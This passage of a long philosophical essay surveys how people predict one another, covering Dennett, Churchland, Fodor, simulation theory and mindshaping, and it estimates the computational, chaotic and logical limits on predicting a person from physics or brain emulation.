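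Nozick's Martians can therefore still predict everything he supposed they could. But it doesn't follow that we are believers only from our own point of view. The broker's order could have taken many other forms and had the same effect, whether or not any Martian was interested in that fact, just as a spark plug is replaceable whether or not the mechanic knows it.

### The copper atom on Churchill's nose

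The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), but he concedes at the start that physics could in principle predict the outcome. He considers a single copper atom at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in Parliament Square. The atom is there because Churchill was prime minister, served in the House of Commons nearby, and helped lead the Allies to victory in the Second World War. It is customary to honour such leaders with statues, which are traditionally made of bronze, and bronze contains copper.

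Deutsch grants that a complete theory of particles could in principle start from the state of the solar system at some earlier date and predict how probable such a statue was. The theory would describe the atom's journey from the mine through the smelter to the sculptor's studio. The calculation would also have to cover the war, which is part of the statue's history, as an enormously complicated movement of particles across the world. Deutsch says that someone who could follow it would know that the atom was certain, or likely, to end up on the statue, but still wouldn't understand why. To understand that, they would have to discover that some arrangements of atoms amount to things like leadership and war, and then find the theories that relate these to each other. In *Hans Ulrich Obrist Interview with David Deutsch*, he starts the atom's history even earlier, in the supernova that created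 it, and comes to the same conclusion.

Dennett uses prediction to decide what people believe, whereas Deutsch denies that prediction is the main purpose of science. He would say that the war explains the statue even if the Martians could forecast the position of every atom in it. Someone who only wanted forecasts could accept Deutsch's whole argument and go on using physics.

Deutsch goes too far when he says that the physical account would explain nothing. If a worker at the foundry had picked up a different ingot, another atom would now be at the tip of the nose, and the statue would look the same. The history of the particles can explain why this atom is there and not one from the next ingot, which Churchill's career can't. But his career explains why there is copper at that spot at all, and would do so whichever ingot was used. The particle history leaves out the same kind of fact as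 the Martians' account of the share order.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland thought that human scientists, like the imaginary Martians, might learn to do without beliefs. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he defends eliminative materialism, the thesis that our common-sense view of the mind is a radically false theory. On this view, a completed neuroscience will replace beliefs and desires rather than explain what they are, much as chemistry replaced the spirits of the alchemists.

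Churchland first argues that folk psychology is a theory. It has laws, though we rarely state them. For example, if someone wants something, believes an action will bring it about and is able to perform that action, she will do so unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. He thinks such laws closely resemble those of physics. Just as physicists attribute numbers to things, such as a mass of five kilograms, and use the mathematical relations between the numbers, we attribute propositions to people, as when we say Maria believes that the line is closed, and use the logical relations between the propositions.

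If folk psychology is a theory, it could turn out to be false, as did the common-sense theory that the heavens turn around us every day. But one can accept that it is a theory without expecting it to be abandoned, as Horgan and Woodward (1985) do in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, which calls it "a sort of common-sense theory". Churchland therefore needs to show that it is a bad theory, and he makes three complaints against it.

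He begins with what folk psychology can't explain. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, creativity, differences in intelligence or why we sleep. It also doesn't explain how people catch a ball on the run, see depth from two flat retinal images or find the right memory in an instant. Learning is a particular problem because, if it consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, we need to know how infants and animals, which have no language, learn to do that.

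Churchland also thinks the theory has stopped improving. People once used it to explain much of nature, and thought the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. We now apply it literally only to humans and the higher animals. Even there, he says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was some 2,500 years ago.

His last complaint is that folk psychology doesn't fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of what human beings are and how they work. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and he sees little prospect of that changing.

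One might reply that beliefs belong to a more abstract level of description that many different physical systems could share. Dennett's point about the share order is similar. Churchland answers with the example of the alchemists, who thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. As chemistry advanced, a stubborn alchemist could have said that having the spirit of mercury just meant being disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated and so on, whatever the substance was made of. No discovery about atoms could then have refuted him. Churchland says the same defence would protect any set of inner states that tradition happened to give us.

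This is a good argument against relying on abstraction alone. It is weaker against Dennett, who thinks talk of beliefs is justified only if it predicts what people do. By Churchland's own account, the alchemists' theory contributed little to their success, which came mostly from craft skills they had learned as apprentices.

Churchland wants to replace beliefs with a method different from the Martians'. He imagines a future theory that describes the brain's state as a kind of solid in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how such solids move and change. Scientists couldn't specify the solids exactly, but, as in astronomy, approximations would be good enough to predict behaviour well, at least in the short term. Champagne portrays him as committed to a complete physical description and objects that no science works that way. Astronomers don't store every position of every planet,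 because Newton's laws let them calculate the positions from far less information. The objection is sound, but Churchland's example doesn't require a complete description, since his imagined neuroscientists also take shortcuts and deny only that beliefs are the right ones.

Some critics say eliminative materialism refutes itself. If there are no beliefs, Churchland doesn't believe it, and his statement of it is meaningless noise. This resembles Dennett's claim that the Martians must see themselves as agents. Churchland replies that the criticism assumes a theory of meaning based on beliefs, which is part of what he is questioning. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone could have "refuted" a person who denied the existence of vital spirit by arguing that without it the speaker would be dead.

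He is right that the criticism begs the question, but he still needs another account of what it is to assert something. *Contrary Views*, a review of a later collection of the Churchlands' essays, says that giving up beliefs probably also means giving up the meanings of words and sentences and the picture of human nature that runs through the arts and humanities.

### Fodor's reply from everyday success

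In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor begins his defence of folk psychology with how well it works. In his example, a stranger in Arizona phones him in New York and asks him to lecture in Arizona next Tuesday. Fodor agrees and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, he gets off the plane and the stranger is there to meet him. If he isn't on it, a problem with the airline is a more likely explanation than a flaw in the theory. Fodor says that mechanics won't help anyone predict where his body will be next Thursday, and that it is better to ask him.

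We overlook this success because it is so common, and notice the failures more. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia wakes in a wood to find that Lysander, who loves her, has gone, and concludes that his rival Demetrius must have murdered him. She is wrong, because a fairy has interfered, but Fodor points out that her mistake involves a lot of reasoning. She combines several generalisations, such as that rivals wish each other ill and that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. These are weaker than the rule that rivals kill each other, which would be false. Sayings about the weather, such as the one about red skies at night, don't combine like this and aren't very reliable.

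Finally, Fodor argues that we have nothing to replace folk psychology with. He grants that it might be dispensable in principle, but says that geology might be too, since every river is a physical object, and that this gives nobody a reason to stop believing in rivers. *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, a 1991 review of the book by Stich and two colleagues, adds that critics bear the burden of proving that there couldn't be a respectable science of beliefs.

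Churchland had already answered an argument like this in 1981. He calls our success in predicting each other "remarkable", so he and Fodor agree that Fodor's host will find him at the airport. But he says we can't judge a theory by its successes alone, and he suspects that we create some of folk psychology's successes by applying it where it works and forcing our interpretations to fit. The lecture notes *PHL471* compare his position to a criticism of medicine before the discovery of germs. Doctors then might have saved more people than they killed, even though they went from autopsies to deliveries without washing their hands. If medicine had stayed like that for centuries, a critic could have admitted that it helped people and still demanded something better.

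Forced interpretation is a real danger when we explain what someone has already done, but it can't account for Fodor's airport example, in which he and his host settled the day, flight and place in advance. Reinterpretation afterwards could not have put him on the plane. Most of the failures Churchland lists concern how the brain works. A theory could be useless for explaining sleep or depth perception and still be excellent at predicting who will turn up to a meeting.

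Fodor's argument is therefore a strong defence of using beliefs to predict people, but weaker evidence that the brain contains anything much like them. Churchland would need a rival theory that could predict where Fodor will be on Tuesday, and he didn't expect one soon. In *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1996), he wrote that the brain is too complex for anyone to predict its behaviour except in the broadest outlines or over the shortest periods. Even in 1981, he allowed that after neuroscientists had given up the concept of belief, other people might keep using it because they had no practical need to stop.

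## The case that people are mostly predicted in other ways

Fodor and Churchland both assume that people predict one another by attributing beliefs, though they disagree about whether beliefs are real. Other philosophers doubt this assumption. They agree that nobody could forecast Maria's evening from the motion of her particles, but they think someone can expect her at the nursery by half past six without working out what a rational agent with her beliefs and desires would do. The predictor may instead imagine herself in Maria's position or rely on what parents normally do. Maria may also make herself easier to predict by trying to be the punctual parent everyone takes her for.

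### Putting oneself in the other person's place

A chess player can guess her opponent's next move by pretending to have the opponent's aims and information, deciding what she would play, and expecting the opponent to play it. According to simulation theory, this is how we usually work out what other people think and what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) says we don't need to store information about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the modern version of the theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender.

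Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, explain simulation by comparing it with testing an aircraft. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed by calculating it from aerodynamics, or by building a model and putting it in a wind tunnel. Imagining the wind tunnel wouldn't be enough, because the imaginary plane would do only what the engineer already knew planes do. But someone who wants to predict a person has a real human mind to experiment with, her own. Normally her beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which passes its decisions to the systems that control her body. To simulate someone else, she disconnects the decision-making system from those that control her body, puts in pretend beliefs and desires, and uses the resulting decision as her prediction.

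In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett asked how simulating another person could work without being a kind of theorising in the end. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what they imagine will depend on what they know about bridges. The wind tunnel comparison answers his question for the decision itself, because the predictor's mind does resemble the other person's. But it doesn't explain how she chooses which beliefs and desires to pretend to have. Goldman says she gives the other person the beliefs she would have formed in his surroundings, and assumes that he shares her basic liking for things such as food, love and warmth. This is close to Dennett's own rules, but Goldman departs from them at the next step, where the predictor makes up her mind without asking what would be rational.

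For most decisions the two methods give the same answer. They should differ where people have quirks that have nothing to do with good reasons. A predictor who runs her own decision-making should reproduce its quirks without knowing about them, just as a model plane will shudder in a wind tunnel if the real one would, even if the engineer doesn't know why. A predictor who reasons about what is sensible should miss those quirks.

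Stich and Nichols found suitable quirks in social psychology. In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of identical garments in a row and strongly preferred those on the right. When asked, nearly all denied that position had influenced them. In another, people bought one-dollar lottery tickets at work. Those whom the seller had handed a ticket later offered to sell it back for an average of $1.96, while those who had picked their own wanted $8.67. Stich asked several large classes of students what they would do in this situation, and almost none foresaw the difference.

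The philosopher Kristin Andrews describes a more careful test in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), her book on everyday prediction. Nichols and his colleagues repeated the lottery and found that people who were given a ticket set an average price of $1.60, while people who chose one set an average of $6.29. They then showed other people a video of someone either receiving or choosing a ticket and asked what price that person would set. The average guesses were $3.47 and $4.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

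Stich and Nichols conclude that we predict people using an incomplete set of generalisations about them. But anyone who followed Dennett's rules would have made the same wrong predictions, because a sensible agent has no reason to prefer the nightgown on the right or to value a ticket more for having picked it. These results count against simulation, but they fit Dennett's account just as well as Stich and Nichols's.

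An experiment with young children is harder to reconcile with Dennett's view. Two children saw that a box contained only chocolate nuts. An adult then moved one item from the box to a bag, out of their sight, and told them about the move. Four-year-olds could work out what was in the bag, but most said that the other child, who had the same information, didn't know. They would have answered correctly if they had run their own reasoning on the other child's behalf, or if they had assumed that the other child was rational enough to draw an obvious conclusion. Six-year-olds generally answered correctly, so children seem to learn only gradually how other people come to know things.

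Goldman replied in *In defense of the simulation theory* (1992) that Stich and Nichols had described the theory fairly but exaggerated the damage to it. One possible defence is that the predictors used the wrong inputs, since watching someone choose a ticket may not feel much like owning it. Heal instead restricted simulation to rational thinking, which puts position effects outside its scope. Stich and Nichols call this restriction unprincipled in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997). The restriction would also remove most of the disagreement with Dennett, because someone who reproduces only another person's rational thinking will predict whatever a sensible agent would do.

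The evidence is better that people use themselves as a model in a looser way. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent!" Students who agreed estimated that more than half of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated less than a quarter. If they had all been asking what a sensible student would do, their estimates should have depended less on their own choices. Andrews doesn't count this as full simulation, because the students didn't adjust for differences between themselves and others. She also defends it as a reasonable way to predict what strangers in your own group will do when you know nothing else about them.

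### Habits, roles and traits

Andrews thinks that simulation theorists and their opponents both overstate the role of beliefs in predicting people. Her view, called pluralism, is that people use many methods of prediction, and that attributing beliefs and desires isn't the most common. For example, a customer who asks a bank teller for $100 can expect to get it without considering what the teller believes or imagining being him. She knows that tellers are supposed to hand over the money and nearly always have, and she expects the same of a cash machine for the same reasons.

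Andrews applies the same reasoning to Dennett's example of the bottle of wine. The husband has promised to bring it, and people usually keep promises that are easy to keep. She says that also attributing beliefs and desires to him would not make the prediction more accurate. Fodor's host in Arizona could likewise have relied on the rule that people do what they say they will do.

People make other predictions from situations, stereotypes or character traits. A cyclist who has just finished a long ride will probably be in the kitchen or the shower, and a generous colleague will probably give a better wedding present than a stingy aunt. Past choices can also help when beliefs and desires aren't enough to predict what someone will do. If Curt likes ten of the fifteen flavours in an ice cream shop, his order is hard to predict until we learn that he has pistachio four times out of five.

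Thinking about reasons can even make a prediction worse. Andrews cites a study in which students predicted whether they would be friendly to another student. Those asked to consider their reasons made more confident but less accurate predictions. She attributes this to people settling on the first plausible reason they think of. But the students were predicting their own behaviour, so the study is only indirect evidence about how we predict others. Other ways of predicting people can also go wrong. In another study, people who watched the same film of a girl answering test questions judged her ability differently depending on whether they had first seen her in a poor neighbourhood or a wealthy one.

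Andrews thinks we still sometimes need beliefs to predict someone who has done something odd. If a respectable man turns up in an opium den, as in one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, we can't predict what he will do next from his habits or role. We first have to explain why he is there, perhaps by citing what he believes and wants, and then use that explanation to predict what he will do. She adds that children begin asking "why?" at about three, about six to twelve months before they pass the usual test of whether they understand false beliefs.

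In that test, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box, and his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out. Five-year-olds say he will look in the box, while younger children tend to say the cupboard. Many psychologists take the correct answer to show that a child understands what Maxi believes. Andrews points out that the child might simply have noticed that people look for things where they left them.

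Goldman, who defends the role of belief, accepts that adults use shortcuts but says these may sum up what they learned from many earlier simulations. Andrews answers that infants anticipate what people will do long before they show any understanding of belief, so at least some of these shortcuts must have come first.

The more serious reply is that predicting people from their roles and promises already involves assuming they have goals. If the cash drawer is empty, the customer expects the teller to go and get more money, but she doesn't expect an empty cash machine to do that. Her past experience of tellers handing over cash doesn't explain the difference unless she also sees that the teller is trying to serve her. Andrews also brings in a goal when she discusses another of Dennett's examples, in which someone throws a brick at a person and the person ducks. She says we need only know that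 people duck, but adds that agents "generally try to avoid being hit by flying objects" and that ducking is a good way to do it. An aim and an effective way of achieving it are most of what Dennett's method requires.

Andrews can accept much of this, since she says anyone who predicts people must be able to tell agents from other things. A small child whose father says "I'm going to chase you!" expects him to do it, but wouldn't expect it of a tape recorder playing the same words. On Andrews's view, the child recognises the father as an agent without attributing any particular belief to him. She also notes that chimpanzees and eighteen-month-olds will help someone reaching for an object, which suggests they recognise goals.

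Philosophers still disagree about how much it takes to attribute a belief. Dennett requires very little, since he counts any information an agent can act on as a belief, and the customer surely assumes that the teller can see the empty drawer. If attributing a belief also requires understanding that it might be false, Andrews is probably right that people make many everyday predictions without attributing beliefs.

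### People who make themselves predictable

People also use these methods to influence each other. Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, stress that folk psychology serves many social goals besides prediction and explanation. For example, a waiter who ignores a customer is behaving unusually, but he is also failing to do what a waiter ought to do. If the customer complains, the waiter will probably be easier to predict the next day.

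The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think this kind of influence is the main purpose of folk psychology. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) contrasts her "regulative view" with simulation theory and with the theory that we predict people from stored generalisations. On both of those theories, we understand people by discovering what is already in their minds. McGeer argues that we also form and regulate our minds to fit shared standards of what makes sense. Zawidzki calls this mindshaping. In a keynote talk, Zawidzki (2026) says it begins at birth and continues throughout life, as people learn to fit social roles that make them easy for their community to interpret.

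Suppose Maria's manager tells the whole office that Tom, a new employee, always remembers to lock up. To live up to this reputation, Tom sets a reminder, checks the windows and asks someone to cover for him when he is away. If he forgets one evening, he apologises and takes more care the next. Within a month anyone can predict that the office will be locked at night, but the manager helped to make this true of Tom rather than discovering it. Dennett similarly observed that people who have put a desire into words then want to keep their word.

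Mindshaping might also explain why Dennett's method works as well as it does. Dennett's short explanation was that evolution made people sensible. On the mindshaping account, their parents, teachers and neighbours also made them alike. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* gives Zawidzki's reasoning. Without shaping, people's minds could differ in indefinitely many ways, and a predictor would have too many combinations of beliefs and desires to consider. There are far fewer combinations if everyone in a group has learned to notice the same things and want the same outcomes.

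But people seem to need an understanding of goals before they can shape one another. Before the manager criticises Tom for leaving the door unlocked, she has to know whether he forgot or was letting a courier in. Tom must also want to be reliable and know what that involves. The Cognition and Culture article makes it a condition of Zawidzki's theory that mindshaping can't depend on an ability to read other people's minds if it is to be the foundation of our understanding of them.

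Zawidzki's answer begins with infants, who seem to treat hands, boxes and teddy bears as agents that take the most efficient route to a goal. He thinks this ability could come before mindshaping because it doesn't require a concept of belief. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindshaping* reports that he allows it can develop into something that "looks a lot like the intentional stance". He therefore avoids the circularity by starting from a simple version of Dennett's method.

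The two sides are closer than they first appear. Fernandez Castro (2017), in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, points out that Dennett and the defenders of regulation both emphasise norms. Dennett's predictor asks what an agent ought to do according to standards of rationality, while McGeer and Zawidzki appeal to the standards of a community. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, rejects McGeer and Zawidzki's claim that reading minds derives from shaping them, and argues that the two complement each other. That seems right for adults. Tom's reputation makes him easier to predict, and his manager relies on predictions about him when she decides what to praise.

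### Evidence that would separate the views

Examples such as the bottle of wine can't settle much, because every view predicts that the wine will arrive. Cases are more useful when habit, good sense and the predictor's own preferences lead to different predictions. On a normal day, all three lead to the prediction that Maria will be at the station at half past five. When the line closes, someone relying on her habits would still expect her at the station, but someone relying on her good sense would expect her at the bus stop. A predictor who hates buses and forgets that Maria doesn't might expect her to take a taxi.

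Researchers could therefore give people different facts about Maria and see which ones change their forecasts, and which make the forecasts more accurate. Andrews describes an experiment that did part of this. People had to predict how many hours a student named Paul would train for next week's track meet. They could find out either how long he had trained for the last one or how hard-working his best friend thought he was, and they preferred the first. This supports Andrews's claim that people value past behaviour, but neither option was about what Paul knew or wanted. A better version would add that he had just heard the meet was cancelled. If people then ignored his past training, they would be predicting from his information and goals.

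Even that wouldn't show how often people predict in this way. Andrews's claim is about ordinary predictions, most of which we notice only when they fail. So researchers would need to sample ordinary predictions as well as the puzzles philosophers invent.

To test mindshaping, researchers could ask people to predict members of an unfamiliar community after telling them what those members had seen and heard. If people predict each other mainly through shared norms, these outsiders should do much worse than a local with the same information. Andrews gives an example of how outsiders and locals can misjudge each other. A Western visitor to a rural town may pity the residents because they have so little schooling, while they pity her because they think a family that lets her travel alone can't care much about her.

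An employer could also praise a random half of the new staff for being reliable, and check whether they became more reliable than the rest. If they did, that would show that attributing a trait can help produce it, but not that mindshaping comes before prediction. Studies of infants are more relevant to that question. A baby who expects a hand to take the shortest path to a toy is predicting from a goal before anyone could have taught her what a waiter or a parent is supposed to do.

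## What it would take to compute a person from physics

People may predict Maria from her beliefs, from her habits or by imagining themselves in her place, but none of them works out the motion of her particles. Anyone who tried would face four obstacles. First, the calculation is too long. Second, nobody can measure the starting state exactly, and small errors can grow quickly. Third, a prediction can change the person it is about. Fourth, the result would be a list of particle positions, which somebody would still have to interpret.

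Computing a person from physics would require a long calculation whose results would be hard to interpret, but these are practical problems. There are also two limits in principle. Quantum mechanics limits what can be measured, and logic limits what can be predicted about a person who learns of the prediction. Both rule out less than they first seem to.

### The length of the calculation

The standard way to simulate matter atom by atom is molecular dynamics. A program works out the force on each atom from its neighbours, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step has to cover an extremely short time because atoms vibrate so fast.

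Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what it would take to simulate a human brain at various levels of detail. They put the number of atoms at about 10²⁶. For a simulation of single molecules, they allowed 10¹⁵ steps for each second of the brain's time and 1,000 arithmetic operations per molecule per step. Applying the same allowance to atoms gives:

10²⁶ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps × 10³ operations = 10⁴⁴ operations for one second

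The fastest publicly ranked supercomputer is LineShine in Shenzhen, which kept first place in the TOP500 ranking in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). TOP500 (2026) measured it at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations a second. At that speed, 10⁴⁴ operations would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ seconds, roughly a hundred million times the age of the universe.

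Even this is optimistic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics*, used the whole of LineShine to simulate 1.34 trillion atoms of a magnetic material, a speck about three micrometres long. Their reported speeds imply that each step took about 24 seconds and required nearly 800,000 operations per atom. Some of those operations tracked each atom's magnetism, which a brain simulation could probably leave out. At the same rate, simulating one second of the speck would take about 770 million years. A brain has some 75 trillion times as many atoms, so simulating one second of it would take about four trillion times the age of the universe.

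Chen and colleagues claim the record only for magnetic materials. They list a 2025 simulation of a non-magnetic material with 1.23 trillion atoms, and *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes a model of reactor steel with 708,600 blocks of two trillion atoms each, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ atoms in total. A brain has 70 million times as many. The steel model also covers years of simulated time, so it can't be following every vibration as molecular dynamics does.

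Adding processors helps only up to a point, because each step depends on the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of a widely used molecular dynamics program on the largest supercomputers. In two of its three test cases, the program reached about 1,000 steps a second whatever the size of the problem, provided it had enough processors. At that pace, 10¹⁵ steps would take about 32,000 years, even if someone could build a machine big enough to simulate the whole brain.

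Storing this information would also be hard. According to *DL_POLY 5* (2025), the positions of 100 million atoms at one moment take up about 1.2 gigabytes. Recording the positions of all the atoms in a brain at one moment would therefore take about 10²⁷ bytes, enough to fill a million billion one-terabyte drives.

None of this makes the calculation impossible in principle. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased a hundred bits, 10⁴⁴ operations would need at least 3 × 10²⁵ joules, which is less than a tenth of what the Sun gives off every second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a million-dollar machine could run their molecular simulation in real time by 2111 if computers kept improving at the rate supercomputers had, or by 2201 at the slower rate of ordinary computers. Such long extrapolations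 are very unreliable, but they show that the obstacle is a lack of computing power.

The estimate also leaves out quantum mechanics, which governs the electrons that hold molecules together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, applied a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave to 100 million atoms, about a billionth of a billionth of a brain. An exact calculation would be much harder, because describing 300 particles that can each be in two states may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that the result would still give only the probabilities of different outcomes.

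Finally, the physicist would need the state of Maria's whole body, which has dozens of times as many atoms as her brain. To predict at half past four where she will be an hour later, the physicist would also need the state of everything else that could affect her in that hour, including the bus driver's brain.

### Measurement and chaos

A physicist with an unlimited computer would still have to measure where all the atoms are. In a chaotic system, small errors in those measurements grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after a time t it is roughly:

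δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast the error grows. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it fails at about the time:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurement extends the forecast surprisingly little. The length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each extra decimal place in the starting data adds the same fixed amount of time.

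Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls that start side by side hit the curved edge at slightly different angles, so they separate as they travel to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the gap between them by at least 2L/R, which is 5. After 12 bounces the gap has grown about 240 million times, so a gap the width of an atom has become 2.4 centimetres. One ball could then hit the middle of a disc while the other misses it. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would let us predict only eight or nine more bounces.

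Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, so the forecast still fails after a similar number of bounces. This limit applies in principle to any predictor.

The argument from chaos applies only to certain questions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would show that human beings can't plan either. Heninger himself explains that people become good at pinball by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

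Chaos among particles can also average out. The molecules in a car tyre collide chaotically, and nobody could say where one of them will be a moment from now, but the tyre's pressure stays the same and a gauge can measure it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, which occurs when events at a large scale don't depend on the details at a much smaller one. Electric currents in a computer fluctuate, but too little to turn a 0 into a 1. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so small eddies can change large ones.

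Brains seem to fall between the computer and the fluid. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments at every scale from molecules to societies and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at almost every one. When researchers flashed a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, its neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above 15 flashes a second, their response became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it becomes rhythmic when the animal smells an odour it has learned.

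AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. The exact time depends on how accurate the copy is and which neurons are involved. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so a copy that started with an error of one part in ten billion would stop matching within a third of a second. During epileptic seizures, errors doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a copy with the same initial error would match for 10 to 17 seconds. Neither would be long enough to predict what Maria will be thinking at half past five.

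But her plan to collect her daughter can be much steadier than her neurons. In the pinball game, nothing pushes the ball back towards its original path. If Maria takes a wrong turning or has to let a full bus go by, she notices and adjusts, because she still wants to get to the nursery. Many different sequences of brain activity can therefore lead her to the same place. Chaos matters more when she has no strong reason to prefer one option, such as when she picks a seat. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so a very small disturbance can sometimes decide between close alternatives.

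In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. If Maria's decisions depended on such states, nobody could duplicate her brain and run the duplicate ahead of time to see what she will do. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains work like this. If only the connections between neurons and their strengths matter, the theorem is no obstacle, just as nobody needs to copy the quantum state of the ink to copy a book. AI Impacts reports that practically all neuroscientists think a model without quantum mechanics would be enough, although the report's author finds it plausible that no such model exists.

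### Predictions that reach the person predicted

Suppose the physicist overcomes all this and tells Maria at five o'clock that she will take the bus. If she dislikes being told what she will do, she may take a taxi to prove him wrong. He could include his announcement in the calculation, but he would find that announcing "bus" leads her to take a taxi and announcing "taxi" leads her to take the bus, so neither announcement would come true.

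The physicist can avoid the problem by sealing his prediction in an envelope. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that secrecy wouldn't always be enough. If Maria had the same data and computing power as the physicist, she could repeat his calculation, learn what he had predicted and do the opposite.

A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson questioned Scriven's assumption that both the predictor and Maria could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out everything Maria will do, including her calculation, and she has to reproduce his whole calculation, so the more either computes, the more the other must. There may be no amount of time and computing power that lets both of them finish. If the predictor doesn't finish, he has failed for lack of computing power, which shows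 nothing special about human beings. If Maria doesn't finish, she can't use his prediction to defy it.

The reply seems right, and even more clearly so for real people. Maria can't do 10⁴⁴ operations on her way to the bus stop, so Scriven's argument gives no reason to think her behaviour is unpredictable to someone who doesn't tell her the prediction.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). Whatever the laws of physics are, any device that observes or predicts the world it is part of has at least one question about that world that it can't answer correctly. In the simplest example, a machine that must reply yes or no is asked whether its next answer will be "no", and either reply is wrong. Wolpert's theorem rules out a Laplacean predictor that is inside the universe and knows everything about it. But the questions it can't answer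 may all be about the predictor itself, so the theorem doesn't show that it couldn't predict where Maria will be at half past five.

These limits don't favour predicting from beliefs over predicting from physics either. A colleague who predicts what Maria will do by asking what she wants will also be wrong if Maria hears the prediction and defies it. The colleague can at least foresee this, knowing how much she hates being told what to do. A person's awareness of what others expect can also help the predictor, as Tom's reputation for locking up helped his manager.

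### Reading the answer out of the particles

If the simulation ever finished, it would output a position and a velocity for each of more than 10²⁶ atoms, and someone would still have to work out which of those atoms made up Maria.

For some questions this would be fairly easy. To learn whether she is at the bus stop, a program could look for a human-shaped body there. It would have to follow her shape rather than the atoms that made up her body at four o'clock, because she has breathed some of them out since then. Learning whether she is waiting for the bus or sheltering from the rain would be much harder, since the atoms may be in almost the same places in both cases. The difference lies in what she is about to do and why. Nozick's Martians had the same trouble telling a real share order from a rehearsal.

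The physicist could have the computer work out how light would fall on the scene and turn the result into a film. Anyone watching would see a woman looking up the road for a bus, so interpretation is a practical obstacle and probably the smallest of the four. But the calculation would produce only the film. To understand it, the viewer would do what people do at real bus stops and use an ordinary understanding of people to work out what the woman wants from what she can see and how she behaves.

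Like the Martians with the share order, the physicist would have to repeat the whole computation to learn what Maria would have done if the tree had missed the railway line. If parts of her brain are chaotic, he would need many runs for each case to see which outcomes are common.

Sandberg and Bostrom, writing about copying brains, think it is entirely possible to learn everything about a brain's parts and how they interact without gaining any insight into how they produce intelligence.

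### Emulating the brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid computing every atom by scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that works in the same way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation that only matches the brain's output. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory or report that there wasn't one.

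Simulating a brain in less detail takes far less computing. The table compares Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating a human brain in real time with LineShine's measured speed.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | LineShines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons fire and how they connect | 10¹⁸ | About half |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | About 4,500 |
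| The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | About 4.5 million |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | About 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts thought that one of the top three levels would be enough. If the simplest of the three is enough, a computer with the raw speed for it already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed of connections between processors are now the main hardware problems for brains the size of a mammal's, but that the lack of data is a more fundamental problem.

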